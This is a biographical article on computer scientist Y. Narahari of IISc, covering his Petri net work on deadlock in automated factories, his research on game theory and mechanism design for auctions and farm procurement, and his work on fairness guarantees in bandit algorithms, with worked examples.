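# Y. Narahari: career, game theory research and work on fairness in AI

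## Education, doctoral thesis and academic career

Yadati Narahari is an Indian computer scientist and an honorary professor at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, where he has spent almost his entire career. His 1987 doctorate was on automated factories, and in particular on deadlock, a state in which every part of a system waits for a resource that another part holds, so nothing can proceed. Since the turn of the century, most of his research has concerned game theory, the study of how parties with their own aims choose when each one's result depends on what the others do. The rest has mostly concerned mechanism design, the design of rules, such as those of an auction, under which self-interested choices lead to a result the designer wants.

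### From student to honorary professor

Narahari was born in 1959, according to *ES II Engineering Specialisation* (2025), a list from the Indian National Academy of Engineering. He took a science degree at A.E.S. National College in Gauribidanur, Karnataka, and planned to do a master's in mathematics in Bangalore, then return to the college to teach. In *It’s difficult to get into IISc. It’s also difficult to get out*, an interview with the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) magazine CONNECT, he recalled that in his final year at the college he did not know IISc existed. A relative of his brother's suggested its three-year engineering degree for B.Sc. graduates. He passed the entrance exam and arrived in August 1979.

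Narahari lists three degrees from IISc: a B.E. in electrical communication engineering (1979–82), an M.E. in the School of Automation (1982–84) and a Ph.D. in the Department of Computer Science and Automation (1984–87), as the school was later renamed. An IISc award notice (2024) dates the doctorate to 1988. N. Viswanadham, who worked on the control of manufacturing systems, supervised both the M.E. and the doctorate. Narahari stayed at IISc despite a job offer from the software company Wipro after his B.E. and an offer of what he called his dream job from the Indian Space Research Organisation after his M.E.

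Narahari's doctoral thesis on automated factories was close to the department's original purpose, which helps explain the choice of topic. Narahari told CONNECT that IISc started the department in 1969 to work on large control problems of the kind that India's space, defence and atomic energy agencies face, and that it only gradually became a computer science department. The thesis won the institute's prize for the best Ph.D. thesis in 1987.

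He then stayed on as a scientific officer and became a lecturer in 1988, an assistant professor in 1989, an associate professor in 1995 and a full professor in 2001. In 1992 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 1997 he spent a sabbatical at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Narahari counts 29 students who finished doctorates with him, most of whom were members of his research group, the Game Theory Lab.

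He chaired his department from December 2009 to July 2014, then was dean of the division above it, Electrical, Electronics, and Computer Sciences, from August 2014 to July 2021. From January 2016 to December 2020 he also ran the campus IT office, which he had named Digital Campus and Information Technology Services (DIGITS). He has described this job in more detail than his other administrative roles.

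When DIGITS began, every department ran its own email server, and the institute kept its records in 16 separate databases that held conflicting information. A student who had moved from a master's to a Ph.D. would appear as a master's student in one database, a doctoral student in another, and as having left in a third. Narahari's team moved between 6,000 and 7,000 users to a single email service and replaced the databases with one commercial package from the software company SAP. The package went live in 2019, and its student records section followed in 2020. Narahari told CONNECT, laughing, that he had always enjoyed nearly everyone's goodwill at the institute and lost all of it in those three years.

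He was then acting director of the Centre for Brain Research at IISc from June 2022 to the end of 2023. He had been on its governing board since early on but did not claim expertise in brain research. He said the centre needed an experienced administrator to maintain the momentum built by its founder, Vijayalakshmi Ravindranath, and to see that a permanent successor was chosen.

He is also joint national coordinator of GenomeIndia, with K. Thangaraj of the Centre for Cellular and Molecular Biology in Hyderabad. This project of the Indian government's Department of Biotechnology maps the genetic diversity of India's population and involves twenty research institutions and national laboratories. According to the news page of IISc's Game Theory Lab, the science minister announced the project's success in February 2024, the prime minister released its data in January 2025, a first paper came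 out in *Nature Genetics* in April 2025, and the main manuscript, *An Atlas of Indian Genetic Diversity*, appeared as a preprint in March 2026.

Narahari's regular appointment ended on 31 July 2024. He has been an honorary professor since then, with a term that runs to July 2029. He still teaches, and was due to co-teach the game theory course with Siddharth Barman between January and April 2026.

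Four Indian academies have elected Narahari a fellow. IISc's lists give the years as 2004 for the Indian National Academy of Engineering, 2007 for the National Academy of Sciences, 2009 for the Indian Academy of Sciences and 2010 for the Indian National Science Academy. He is also a fellow of the IEEE. His entry in VIDWAN, a national database of researchers, lists the IISc Alumni Award for Research Excellence in Engineering (2009), the J.C. Bose National Fellowship from the Department of Science and Technology (2017) and the M.C. Puri award of the Operational Research Society of India (2019).

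In the year he retired, the state of Karnataka chose Narahari for its Sir M. Visvesvaraya award for senior scientists, with a ceremony in September (IISc, 2024). On 30 October, IISc named him a Distinguished Alumnus for 2024, citing his research and his leadership at the institute, and he received the award in December.

### Petri nets and the doctoral thesis

A flexible manufacturing system is an automated factory that can make several kinds of part. Parts on different routes compete for the same machines, vehicles and storage space, which can cause deadlock. With few people on the floor to notice the jam and move a part out of the way, deadlock can stop production altogether. Narahari observed in *Petri net-based techniques for modelling, analysis, and performance evaluation* that researchers had only recently recognised how much deadlock mattered in such factories. Narahari wrote the thesis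 to give engineers a way to prove on paper whether a given factory could deadlock.

The thesis used Petri nets, which are diagrams that model systems in which several things happen at once and share resources. A circle, called a place, stands for a condition such as "the machine is free", and a token in the circle means that the condition holds. A bar, called a transition, stands for an event. A transition can fire only if every place that feeds it has a token. When it fires, it takes one token from each of those places and puts one in each place it leads to. The arrangement of tokens at any moment is the state of the system.

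As an illustration, take a tiny factory with one machine, one vehicle and an endless supply of raw parts. The vehicle brings raw parts to the machine and takes finished ones away, and it can carry one part at a time. Five events can happen:

- **Pick up:** a free vehicle collects a raw part.
- **Load:** a vehicle with a raw part puts it on a free machine, which starts work, and the vehicle is free again.
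- **Finish:** the machine completes the part, which stays on the machine.
- **Unload:** a free vehicle takes the finished part off, and the machine is free again.
- **Deliver:** the vehicle drops off the finished part and is free again.

Each event looks sensible by itself. Starting with everything free, the cell can reach seven states:

| State | Vehicle | Machine | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
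| 1 | free | free | pick up (to 2) |
| 2 | holds raw part | free | load (to 3) |
| 3 | free | working | finish (to 4) or pick up (to 6) |
| 4 | free | holds finished part | unload (to 5) or pick up (to 7) |
| 5 | holds finished part | free | deliver (to 1) |
| 6 | holds raw part | working | finish (to 7) |
| 7 | holds raw part | holds finished part | nothing |

State 7 is a deadlock. The vehicle cannot put down its raw part until the machine is empty, and the machine cannot become empty until the vehicle takes the finished part away. This happens because the vehicle collected a raw part while the machine was still occupied. The deadlock is already unavoidable in state 6, although the vehicle and the machine both still appear busy.

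The dead state is easy to find in a table of seven rows, but the thesis dealt with factories whose tables would be too large to write out. Narahari first modelled each operation or subsystem as a small net, then formed the union of these nets, in which a place shared by several of them appears only once. In the tiny factory, bringing a part, machining it and removing it would be three small nets that meet at places such as "vehicle free". Narahari used the same construction for coloured Petri nets, in which tokens carry a label, such as the type of part, so that one diagram can serve for many similar routes.

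The second step was to compute invariants. An invariant is a weighted count of tokens that never changes, whichever transitions fire. The tiny factory has two, and each of them has weights of one:

- vehicle free + vehicle with raw part + vehicle with finished part = 1
- machine free + machine working + machine with finished part = 1

These look obvious (the vehicle is always doing exactly one thing), but the useful ones are harder to see in a large net. Narahari and Viswanadham (1985), in *A petri net approach to the modelling and analysis*, had already proved the theorem that makes the method practical, which gives the invariants of a union of nets when those of the individual nets are known. The idea is easiest to see when the small nets share places but no transitions. Every event then belongs to one small net and moves tokens only among that net's places. So if a set of weights gives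 a constant count in each small net, no event can change the total. An engineer can work out the small nets and combine the results instead of solving the whole factory from scratch.

The third step uses the invariants to look for deadlock, a state in which no transition can fire. If the tiny factory is deadlocked, "pick up" cannot fire, so the vehicle is not free, and "deliver" cannot fire, so the vehicle has no finished part. By the first invariant, the vehicle must then be holding a raw part. "Finish" and "load" cannot fire either, so the machine is neither working nor free. By the second invariant, it must be holding a finished part. This is state 7, and this method finds it without listing any states.

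Invariants narrow down what a deadlock would have to look like, but a state can satisfy all of them and still be one the factory never reaches. Proving that the deadlock is real therefore also requires a sequence of steps that leads to it, and here the sequence pick up, load, pick up, finish does so. Proving the absence of deadlock can be simpler, because it is enough to show that the invariants rule out every possible dead state.

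A small change to the tiny factory shows this. The vehicle may now collect a raw part only when the machine is free, and it reserves the machine as it does so. In the net, "pick up" now also uses up the "machine free" token, and "load" no longer needs one. The second invariant becomes vehicle with raw part + machine free + machine working + machine with finished part = 1. If nothing can fire, the vehicle holds neither a raw part, which it could load, nor a finished one, which it could deliver, so it must be free. The machine is not working, so it is either free, in which case the vehicle can pick up, or holding a finished part, in which case the vehicle can unload. Something can therefore always fire, so there is no deadlock. States 6 and 7 disappear and the other five remain. The rule does not reduce what this factory can produce, since every pickup it forbids led to a deadlock.

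Narahari applied the method to a working plant, General Electric's flexible manufacturing system at Erie, Pennsylvania. He built the system's net piece by piece, formally proved that several types of deadlock existed in it, and suggested strategies for preventing or avoiding them. He also proved that a three-stage automated transfer line, in which every part visits the machines in the same order, could not deadlock under the operating conditions he assumed. The two results are more persuasive together than either would be alone, because they show that the method could both find deadlocks and prove a design free of them.

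### Adding time

A factory can be slow even if it never jams, so in the last step of the thesis Narahari attached durations to the transitions. He could then use the same kind of net to estimate performance, such as how many parts a factory makes in an hour or how long its machines stand idle.

One of his two methods used generalized stochastic Petri nets, in which some transitions fire at once and others wait for a random time that follows an exponential distribution. With this distribution, the chance that a job ends in the next second does not depend on how long it has already run. The current arrangement of tokens is therefore enough to predict what comes next, and the net can be treated as a Markov chain, a random process with well-understood mathematics. Narahari and his colleagues wrote a software package to solve such models and applied it to four factories: the transfer line, a cell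 with robots that handle materials, a simple system with three machines and two types of part, and the General Electric plant.

Real machines, though, often take the same time for every part, so the second kind of net allows fixed durations as well as random ones. These nets are harder to analyse, and existing methods did not work when two or more fixed-time operations ran at once, as they normally do in a factory. The thesis gave a set of conditions under which regenerative simulation can be used instead. The simulated system keeps returning to a point from which its future no longer depends on its past. Each stretch between returns counts as an independent sample, so a single long run yields estimates with valid error bars. Narahari argued that the factory models he cared about met the conditions.

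In his thesis, Narahari also applied the technique outside manufacturing, to the fault-tolerant multiprocessor (FTMP), a highly reliable computer that he describes as serving air traffic control. Other researchers had modelled it as a network of queues. His nets added features missing from their model: the separate behaviour of each class of job, the priorities for using the shared connection between processors, and the gradual loss of performance as processors fail.

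### Preventing deadlock and avoiding it

The thesis proved that the Erie plant could jam, or deadlock. Viswanadham, Narahari and Johnson (1990) distinguished two remedies in *Deadlock prevention and deadlock avoidance in flexible manufacturing systems*. In prevention, engineers set the factory's rules at the design stage so that deadlock can never occur. In avoidance, an online controller based on a Petri net tracks the system's state while the factory runs and decides which moves to allow.

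For prevention, they used the reachability graph, a map of every state the factory can reach and every move between those states. The table of seven states above is a reachability graph in words. A designer can use the graph to see which moves lead to a dead end and rule them out, as the reservation rule did for the tiny factory.

The map becomes unmanageable for larger factories. Ten copies of the tiny factory running side by side have 7<sup>10</sup> combined states, or about 282 million, and in a real plant the cells share vehicles and storage, so an engineer cannot study them separately. Viswanadham and colleagues concluded that this method of prevention was not feasible for systems like the one at Erie, and they developed a general online controller for such plants instead. The controller doesn't need the full map because it deals only with the factory's current state and the moves available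 from it.

Later researchers treated this as an early step. *Deadlock Avoidance for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems* lists Viswanadham and colleagues among the notable methods of avoidance, but it classes all of them as sub-optimal and points out that a controller working in real time has no time to solve computationally hard problems. Research on prevention also continued after the 1990 result. *A survey and comparison of Petri net-based deadlock prevention policies* reviews two decades of work and finds that prevention with Petri nets had received an enormous amount of attention. Prevention had been infeasible because it required listing every state, so there was still room for cleverer methods that work from the structure of the net.

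In *Markovian models for deadlock analysis in automated manufacturing systems*, Narahari, Viswanadham and Krishna Prasad (1990) modelled factories where deadlock remains possible as Markov chains with absorbing states, which the process can enter but never leave. This joins the two halves of the thesis by making it possible to calculate the probability of deadlock and the expected time until it occurs. Suppose the vehicle in the tiny factory has a 1% chance in each cycle of making the early pickup that causes deadlock. The factory would then produce 99 parts on average before deadlocking, and a test run of 20 parts would probably show nothing wrong.

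*Stochastic modelling of flexible manufacturing systems* (Viswanadham, Narahari and Johnson, 1992) compares Markov chains, networks of queues and Petri nets with random timing as ways to predict a factory's performance, and treats deadlock as an important source of lost output. In the same year, Narahari and Viswanadham published a 592-page textbook on the whole subject, *Performance Modeling of Automated Manufacturing Systems*. The last joint paper on Viswanadham's list of manufacturing publications appeared in *Manufacturing Systems* in 1994 and covers how factories perform over limited periods, before they reach a steady state.

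## Game theory, mechanism design and the Game Theory Lab

Narahari moved gradually from studying factories to game theory, mostly between 2002 and 2005, by way of supply chains and electronic commerce. The Game Theory Lab's *Research and Development Projects* lists work on purchasing auctions for Intel and supply chains for General Motors, as well as a Petri net simulator of naval battles that his group built for an Indian defence laboratory as late as 2003. According to a lab poster at IISc, his students interned at Bell Labs in 2002 and General Motors in 2003. By 2005 game theory was well established in his work. *Combinatorial auctions for electronic business* (Narahari and Dayama, 2005) is an introduction to auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods, and IISc's archive has two book chapters by Narahari and his students on games in networks.

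Supply chains linked Narahari's work on manufacturing to game theory. They raise many of the same questions about cost and scheduling as a factory, but their parts belong to different companies or managers, and a supplier may well misstate its costs to get a better price. Some of the mathematics also carried over. In a paper listed in the Game Theory Lab's *Journal Publications*, Kameshwaran and Narahari (2009) solve an optimization problem that comes up in manufacturing planning, supply chain design and auctions with volume discounts.

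Narahari told CONNECT that the field's central question is how to design games in which players who pursue only their own benefit still serve society's goals.

### Why a supplier would tell the truth

Rules are incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting the truth. Suppose a buyer needs a part that three suppliers can make, A at a cost of 100, B at 110 and C at 130. The buyer doesn't know these costs. The suppliers submit sealed bids, the lowest bidder wins, and the buyer pays the winner the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, A wins, receives 110 and makes a profit of 10.

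A cannot improve on this. Any bid below 110 still wins and brings in 110, because B's bid sets the price. A bid above 110 loses the order and the profit of 10. B could win only by bidding below 100, and would then receive 100 for a part that costs it 110. C would lose 30 in the same way. If B or C bids higher, it still doesn't win. A supplier's bid affects whether it wins, but not how much it receives if it does, so bidding its true cost is best whatever the others do. Economists call this strong form of truthfulness dominant strategy incentive compatibility.

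The buyer pays 110 for a part that costs 100 to make, and the extra 10 is what the buyer pays to get truthful bids. Without B, the extra would be 30. Paying A only its own bid would not necessarily save the money, because A could then gain by bidding just under 110 instead of 100. The rule also does not prevent collusion. If A persuades B to bid above 130, C's bid sets the price, and A and B have an extra 20 to share.

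The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this rule to larger purchases. It pays each winner the lowest total cost at which the other suppliers could have filled the order, minus the cost of what they actually supply. In the example, the payment is 110 minus zero.

Some of the lab's early work tried to reduce the premium by accepting a weaker form of truthfulness. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility, telling the truth is each participant's best strategy on average, provided the others are truthful too. Narahari, Hemachandra and colleagues (2009) used it to design a mechanism for forming a supply chain whose managers know their own costs, and found that the mechanism cost significantly less than VCG methods. But such a mechanism relies on everyone having a reasonable idea of the range of possible costs.

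### Selling advertisements

Search engines auction the advertising slots beside their results. In the generalized second price auction, each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked just below. With several slots, this auction isn't truthful, though it resembles the truthful rule above. Say the top slot gets 100 clicks a day and the next one 80, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 9 and 5. If all of them bid truthfully, the first gets the top slot, pays 9 a click and gains 100 × (10 − 9) = 100. If it bids 8 instead, it gets the second slot, pays 5 a click and gains 80 × (10 − 5) = 400.

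Garg and Narahari (2009) compared this auction with VCG and derived a third, which they called OPT. It maximizes the search engine's expected revenue while remaining Bayesian incentive compatible and leaving no advertiser worse off for taking part.

To rank ads well, though, a search engine also needs each ad's click rate, and it has to learn a new ad's rate by showing the ad. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") with unknown average rewards and learns from the results. Regret is the expected reward the algorithm loses compared with the best policy it is measured against. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

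Learning makes truthfulness harder to achieve. Bids affect which ads the engine shows, and the engine only learns about the ads it shows, so an advertiser may be able to influence what it learns by bidding falsely. The engine may also need to know how many clicks a rival's ad would have received in order to set a truthful price, but it can't observe that if it didn't show the ad.

In a 2014 paper in the Game Theory Lab's *Conference Publications*, Debmalya Mandal and Narahari studied auctions of several ad slots in which bidding truthfully must be the best choice however the clicks turn out. They proved that such an auction cannot have sublinear regret if an ad's chance of a click depends on the other ads shown. The same holds, in general, if it depends on the ad's position. They also designed a truthful mechanism for an exception, in which only position matters and an ad that gets a click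 in a low slot would also have got one in any higher slot. This exception is fairly narrow, since a well-known brand at the top of the page could easily draw clicks away from the ads below.

The lab used the same approach for hiring people online to label data. Jain, Gujar and colleagues (2014) designed a mechanism for choosing a group of workers that reaches a guaranteed accuracy as cheaply as possible, when the workers' accuracy is unknown and they may lie about their costs.

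### Finding influential people

A company might promote a product by giving samples to a few people and hoping they tell others. Choosing the most popular people can be wasteful, because they may all know the same people. Narayanam and Narahari (2010), in *A shapley value-based approach to discover influential nodes in social networks*, treated the choice as a cooperative game, in which each group of players has a value. According to *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015), the value of a group in their game is the number of people in it or directly linked to someone in it.

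The Shapley value is a way to divide the credit for a group's value among its members. People join the group one at a time in a random order, and each person's contribution is the amount by which the value rises when they join. A person's Shapley value is their average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [value of those before i together with i − value of those before i]

Here n is the number of people, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

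Suppose that in a group of three people, Asha knows Bina and Chitra, but they don't know each other. If Asha joins first, she adds 3, because she reaches everyone. She adds 1 if she joins second and nothing if she joins last. Her Shapley value is therefore (3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 4/3. The same calculation gives Bina and Chitra 5/6 each, and the three values add up to 3, the value of the whole group.

The number of possible orders grows so quickly that Narayanam and Narahari estimated the values from a sample. Their SPIN algorithms choose people with high values one at a time, leaving out the neighbours of those already chosen. They tested SPIN on four randomly generated networks and six real ones, including networks of jazz musicians, political books and scientific co-authors. They reported that SPIN was more powerful and more computationally efficient than well-known alternatives.

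Adamczewski and Matejczyk (2014), in *How good is the Shapley value-based approach to the influence maximization problem?*, called the evaluation of SPIN very preliminary because it relied on approximate Shapley values. They also noted that the method did not scale to networks of more than about 15,000 nodes. A later thesis from the lab, *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017), also reports that SPIN cannot handle very large networks. In its simulations, reducing the scores of people near those already chosen worked better than excluding neighbours outright.

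*Group based Centrality for Immunization of Complex Networks* (2018) credits Michalak and colleagues with a fast, exact way to calculate the values. The group reaches a person with d links as soon as that person or one of their d neighbours joins. Each of these d + 1 people is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/(d + 1) of the credit. Asha gets 1/3 for herself and 1/2 for each friend, which again makes 4/3. The calculation time grows only with the number of people and links, so calculation is no longer the main obstacle. The game itself is still limited because it counts only direct links, while news can travel much further.

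### The lab, its graduates and its books

The lab existed before it was called the Game Theory Lab. IISc lists a July 2024 video about its development over three decades, which would put its beginnings in the mid-1990s, when Narahari still worked mainly on manufacturing. The 2005 paper on combinatorial auctions gives his address as the Electronic Enterprises Lab. By May 2009 the lab was called the Electronic Commerce Laboratory, according to the slides *Determining Top-k Nodes in Social Networks using Shapley Value* (Narayanam, 2009).

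Eleven of Narahari's 29 doctoral graduates teach at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). Ganesh Ghalme joined IIT Hyderabad in 2022, and Sreedurga Gogulapati followed in November 2025 after a fellowship at the University of Edinburgh. Arpita Biswas is an assistant professor at Rutgers University in the United States. Sujit Gujar, who worked on the auctions for advertising and data labelling, is at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad.

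Narahari wrote a monograph, *Game Theoretic Problems in Network Economics and Mechanism Design Solutions* (2009), with Dinesh Garg, Ramasuri Narayanam and Hastagiri Prakash. IISc Press and World Scientific published his textbook, *Game Theory and Mechanism Design*, in March 2014. IIT Hyderabad's *Course Details* lists it first among three suggested references for an elective of the same name, ahead of two standard international textbooks. This is good evidence that another institution uses the book, though it is not entirely independent, since two of his former students teach in the department. Narahari uses only the blackboard in his own game theory classes. He told CONNECT that he had once polled a class halfway through a course taught from slides, and 90% wanted the blackboard back.

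### Buying seed and fertilizer

Narahari's work on farming began after he met P.V. Suryakumar of India's National Bank for Agriculture and Rural Development (NABARD) by chance. NABARD funded a project from October 2021. Students were reluctant to join because they wanted projects that would help them get good jobs. Narahari knew they liked deep learning, so he put the term in the project titles and jokingly called this "a mechanism design for attracting students". The state-owned company Bharat Electronics joined him in a second project, on buying farm supplies, in December 2022.

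Most Indian farmers have less than five acres and buy their seed, fertilizer and pesticide on credit, often from middlemen who then control the sale of the crop. These supplies make up about half of the farmers' costs. A farmer collective can combine its members' orders and bargain for a better price. The lab visited two collectives near Bangalore, each with about 1,000 members, and designed auctions for them.

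In *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Efficient Procurement of Agricultural Inputs for Farmers* (2022), Bhardwaj, Fatima and colleagues simulated the purchase of five varieties of chili seed in VCG auctions, whose payment rule leads suppliers to bid truthfully. The average bill was $95,811 without volume discounts and $89,891 with them, a saving of 6.2%. But this saving mostly reflects the discounts assumed in the simulation, which were 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% on successive quarters of an order, an average of 6.25%. Savings in practice would depend on whether suppliers offered such discounts. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledged "a wide gap" between their simulation and actual use.

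VCG also doesn't minimize what the buyer pays or guarantee that suppliers find the result fair. The example of the three suppliers shows why it is hard to meet all these goals at once. Suppose the buyer now needs three crates, and a crate costs A 100, B 110 and C 130. If A can fill the whole order, VCG pays it 330. But a collective may want several suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one. If each supplies one crate, paying them their stated costs comes to 340, but gives them all a reason to overstate those costs. A and B would also envy C, who gets 130 for the same quantity. To remove the envy, the buyer would have to pay each supplier at least 130, or 390 in total. Even then, C could demand more, because the buyer requires three winners and has no other supplier to replace it.

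In *Designing Fair, Cost-optimal Auctions based on Deep Learning for Procuring Agricultural Inputs*, Bhardwaj, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) looked for a compromise using two neural networks that take the suppliers' bids as input. One network divides the order among the suppliers. The other sets each supplier's payment at between one and two times its stated cost, so no supplier receives less than it asked for.

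Training minimizes the total bill plus a set of penalties. One penalty depends on how much a supplier could gain by lying, which a separate search estimates by trying false bids. The paper's term for this gain is regret, which has a different meaning for bandit algorithms. Another penalty depends on envy, meaning how much more a supplier would earn with another supplier's order and payment. A third applies when too few suppliers win a large enough share.

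The main test had five simulated suppliers, a base price of $5 a unit and, where the rule applied, at least three winners. These are the average bills over more than 12,000 simulated purchases:

| Auction | 5,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | $27,935 | $52,930 |
| VCG, three winners | $30,550 | $60,100 |
| Lowest cost | $27,550 | $51,950 |
| Lowest cost, low envy | $27,700 | $52,350 |
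| Lowest cost, three winners | $29,050 | $56,800 |
| Lowest cost, low envy, three winners | $29,600 | $54,050 |

For 5,000 units, reducing envy added about 0.5% to the lowest bill, while requiring three winners added 5.4%. Doing both added 7.4%, but the bill was still 3% lower than under VCG with three winners.

The figures for 10,000 units are harder to trust. Adding the envy requirement to the three-winner auction reduced the bill from $56,800 to $54,050, but an extra requirement can never lower the true minimum. Either the network in the fifth row missed a much cheaper solution, or the one in the sixth did not fully meet its requirements. The difference is nearly 5%, more than the saving over plain VCG in either column. The paper also gives no figures for the envy or the gain from lying that remained after training, so it's hard to know how fair or truthful these auctions were, whereas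 VCG is provably truthful.

In the 2023 paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues reported "euphoria" at the two collectives and said they were deploying the auctions there. They expected convincing farmers to be a key difficulty. Farmers are probably harder to convince with a neural network than with VCG, which they had recommended a year earlier partly because it was easy to explain. Narahari told CONNECT that the lab had demonstrated its algorithms through mobile apps, and NABARD published an article on the project's findings in April 2024. But neither auction paper contains field results, and there appear to be no published figures on what farmers saved or earned.

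The lab has since turned to the selling side of the market. *Deep Learning Based Auction Design for Selling Agricultural Produce through Farmer Collectives* (Bhardwaj, Rao and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction in which the collective sells its members' crops, with discounts for large buyers. The auction aims to maximize Nash social welfare, which multiplies the participants' gains instead of adding them, so a result that leaves anyone with almost nothing scores badly.

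### Crop prices and carbon

Farmers also have to decide what to grow months before they know what it will sell for. In 2023 the lab presented a deep learning method for predicting crop prices, and a master's student, Jaydeep Pawar, won a prize for a project that added geographical information to such forecasts. The lab also built a planning tool that uses past prices and yields, predicted demand and transport costs to suggest how much of each crop a district should plant. The tool accounts for only some farmers following the plan. According to the Game Theory Lab's *Research Group*, a research intern is now trying out large language models for price prediction, and the staff includes two agricultural economists.

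The lab's most recent farming work is a 63-page survey in *Carbon Farming* by Priyanka, Charan and colleagues (2026), with Narahari as the last of 13 authors. Carbon farming means growing crops in ways that store carbon in soil and plants and reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Farmers could earn money by selling carbon credits, but buyers need to know how much carbon a farm has stored. The Game Theory Lab's *AI and Game Theory for Carbon Farming* suggests that AI could help measure the carbon, and that game theory could help design the markets and encourage farmers to take part.

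Narahari had worked on similar problems before. Radhika, Narahari and colleagues (2010) studied how a company should allocate carbon credits when it doesn't know its divisions' true preferences. Bagchi, Biswas, Narahari and colleagues (2013) designed payments that reward suppliers for reporting their emissions accurately. A student in the lab is now designing carbon markets for small farmers in India.

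## Fairness as a guarantee in algorithms

The lab's auctions for farm supplies used a neural network trained to keep a penalty for unfairness small. In most of Narahari's other work on the subject, fairness is a condition stated in advance, such as a minimum share for each participant, with a proof that an algorithm meets it. Anyone can check that claim, but the proof doesn't establish that the condition was the right one to choose.

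Much of this work came from doctoral students. IISc lists four who defended theses on fairness between June 2023 and May 2024: Shivika Narang on matching problems, Anand Krishna on individual and collective measures of fairness, Gogulapati Sreedurga on public budgets, and Vishakha Patil on online decisions.

### A minimum share for every arm

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over discrimination in the targeting of housing advertisements. This case motivated *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2021). If a system that only maximizes revenue from clicks learns that men click on a housing ad slightly more often than women, it will show the ad mostly to men, because showing it to women earns less. This can happen even if no one designed the system to discriminate.

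Patil wrote the paper with Ganesh Ghalme, Vineet Nair and Narahari. A preprint came out in 2019, a conference version in 2020 and the journal version in June 2021.

The setting is again the multi-armed bandit problem, here with k arms to choose from. Patil and colleagues gave each arm i a fairness quota r<sub>i</sub>, the minimum share of rounds in which the algorithm must choose it. They were mainly interested in quotas below 1/k, since they considered it unfair in itself to promise any arm more than an equal share. They also allowed a tolerance α, the number of rounds by which an arm may fall behind. The algorithm is α-fair if, for every arm and after every round t,

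⌊r<sub>i</sub>t⌋ − N<sub>i</sub>(t) ≤ α

Here N<sub>i</sub>(t) is the number of times the algorithm has chosen arm i so far, and the brackets mean rounding down. The tolerance is a fixed number of rounds, so it matters less over time. With a quota of 0.3 and a tolerance of 2, an arm is guaranteed at least 2,998 of the first 10,000 rounds instead of 3,000.

### How the algorithm keeps its promise

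Before each round, the algorithm works out every arm's shortfall, which is its quota times the number of rounds so far, minus the number of times the algorithm has chosen it. There are two cases:

- If any shortfall exceeds α, choose the arm with the largest shortfall.
- Otherwise, let a learning algorithm choose.

Any bandit algorithm can do the learning. Suppose a website has one advertising slot and two ads, one for a chain store and one for a local shop. The shop has a quota of 0.3, the chain has none, and α is zero. Even if the learning algorithm always picks the chain, the first ten displays go like this:

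| Display | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's shortfall | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Ad shown | chain | shop | chain | chain | shop | chain | chain | shop | chain | chain |

The shop gets three displays out of ten, and at no point is it a whole display behind.

With many arms this is harder to prove, because several can fall behind together and the algorithm can choose only one per round. The proof divides the range of shortfalls from α to α + 1 into k equal intervals. The guarantee fails for an arm only if its shortfall rises above the top interval. In a round when the algorithm doesn't choose an arm, the arm's shortfall grows by r<sub>i</sub>, which is less than 1/k, so it moves up at most one interval. When the algorithm does choose the arm, its shortfall drops by 1 − r<sub>i</sub>, which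 is enough to take it from any interval to the bottom one or below α.

Patil and colleagues proved by induction that the top step never holds more than one arm, the top two steps never more than two, and so on down. If the top two steps hold two arms, the algorithm chooses the higher one, which drops to the bottom, so only the other can be on the top step after that round. The same reasoning applies to the top three steps and each larger group. An arm on the top step is always chosen next, so none climbs past it. The learning algorithm chooses only when no shortfall exceeds α, and from there no arm can climb past the bottom step in one round.

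Nothing in this argument depends on the rewards. The guarantee therefore holds even if the learning algorithm is bad, or its estimates are wrong.

The journal version extends the proof to quotas below 1/(k − 1). Above that limit, the guarantee can fail. In a simulation with 12 arms, three of them with quotas of 0.3, some arms fell further behind than the tolerance allowed, but always by less than one round. Patil and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the excess always stays below one round.

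### What a quota costs

Suppose people click on the chain's ad 10% of the time and on the shop's ad 6% of the time. Without a quota, a website operator who knew these rates would show only the chain's ad and expect 1,000 clicks from 10,000 displays. With the quota, the best the operator can do is show the chain's ad 7,000 times and the shop's ad 3,000 times, which gives 700 + 180 = 880 expected clicks. The quota reduces expected clicks by 12%, and learning more about the click rates cannot recover that loss.

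Ordinary regret would include those 120 clicks, although any fair algorithm must lose them. Patil and colleagues therefore defined r-Regret, which compares the algorithm with the best policy that respects the quotas, in this case the one with 880 clicks. This is a sensible way to judge how well the algorithm learns, but r-Regret can be low even when meeting the quotas loses many clicks.

Their main regret theorem uses a standard learning algorithm called UCB1. It chooses the arm with the highest total of average reward so far plus a bonus, √(2 ln t / N<sub>i</sub>), that shrinks as the algorithm tries the arm more often. After T rounds,

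r-Regret ≤ (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>i in S</sub> Δ<sub>i</sub> × [8 ln T / Δ<sub>i</sub>² − (r<sub>i</sub>T − α)]

Δ<sub>i</sub> is the difference in average reward between the best arm and arm i. In the usual analysis of UCB1, 8 ln T / Δ<sub>i</sub>² is roughly the most tries the algorithm needs to identify arm i as worse. S contains the worse arms whose quotas have not yet given them that many tries. Since ln T grows far more slowly than T, every worse arm with a quota above zero eventually leaves S. The second sum then disappears and the bound stops growing, because the algorithm learns enough from the ads it has to show anyway.

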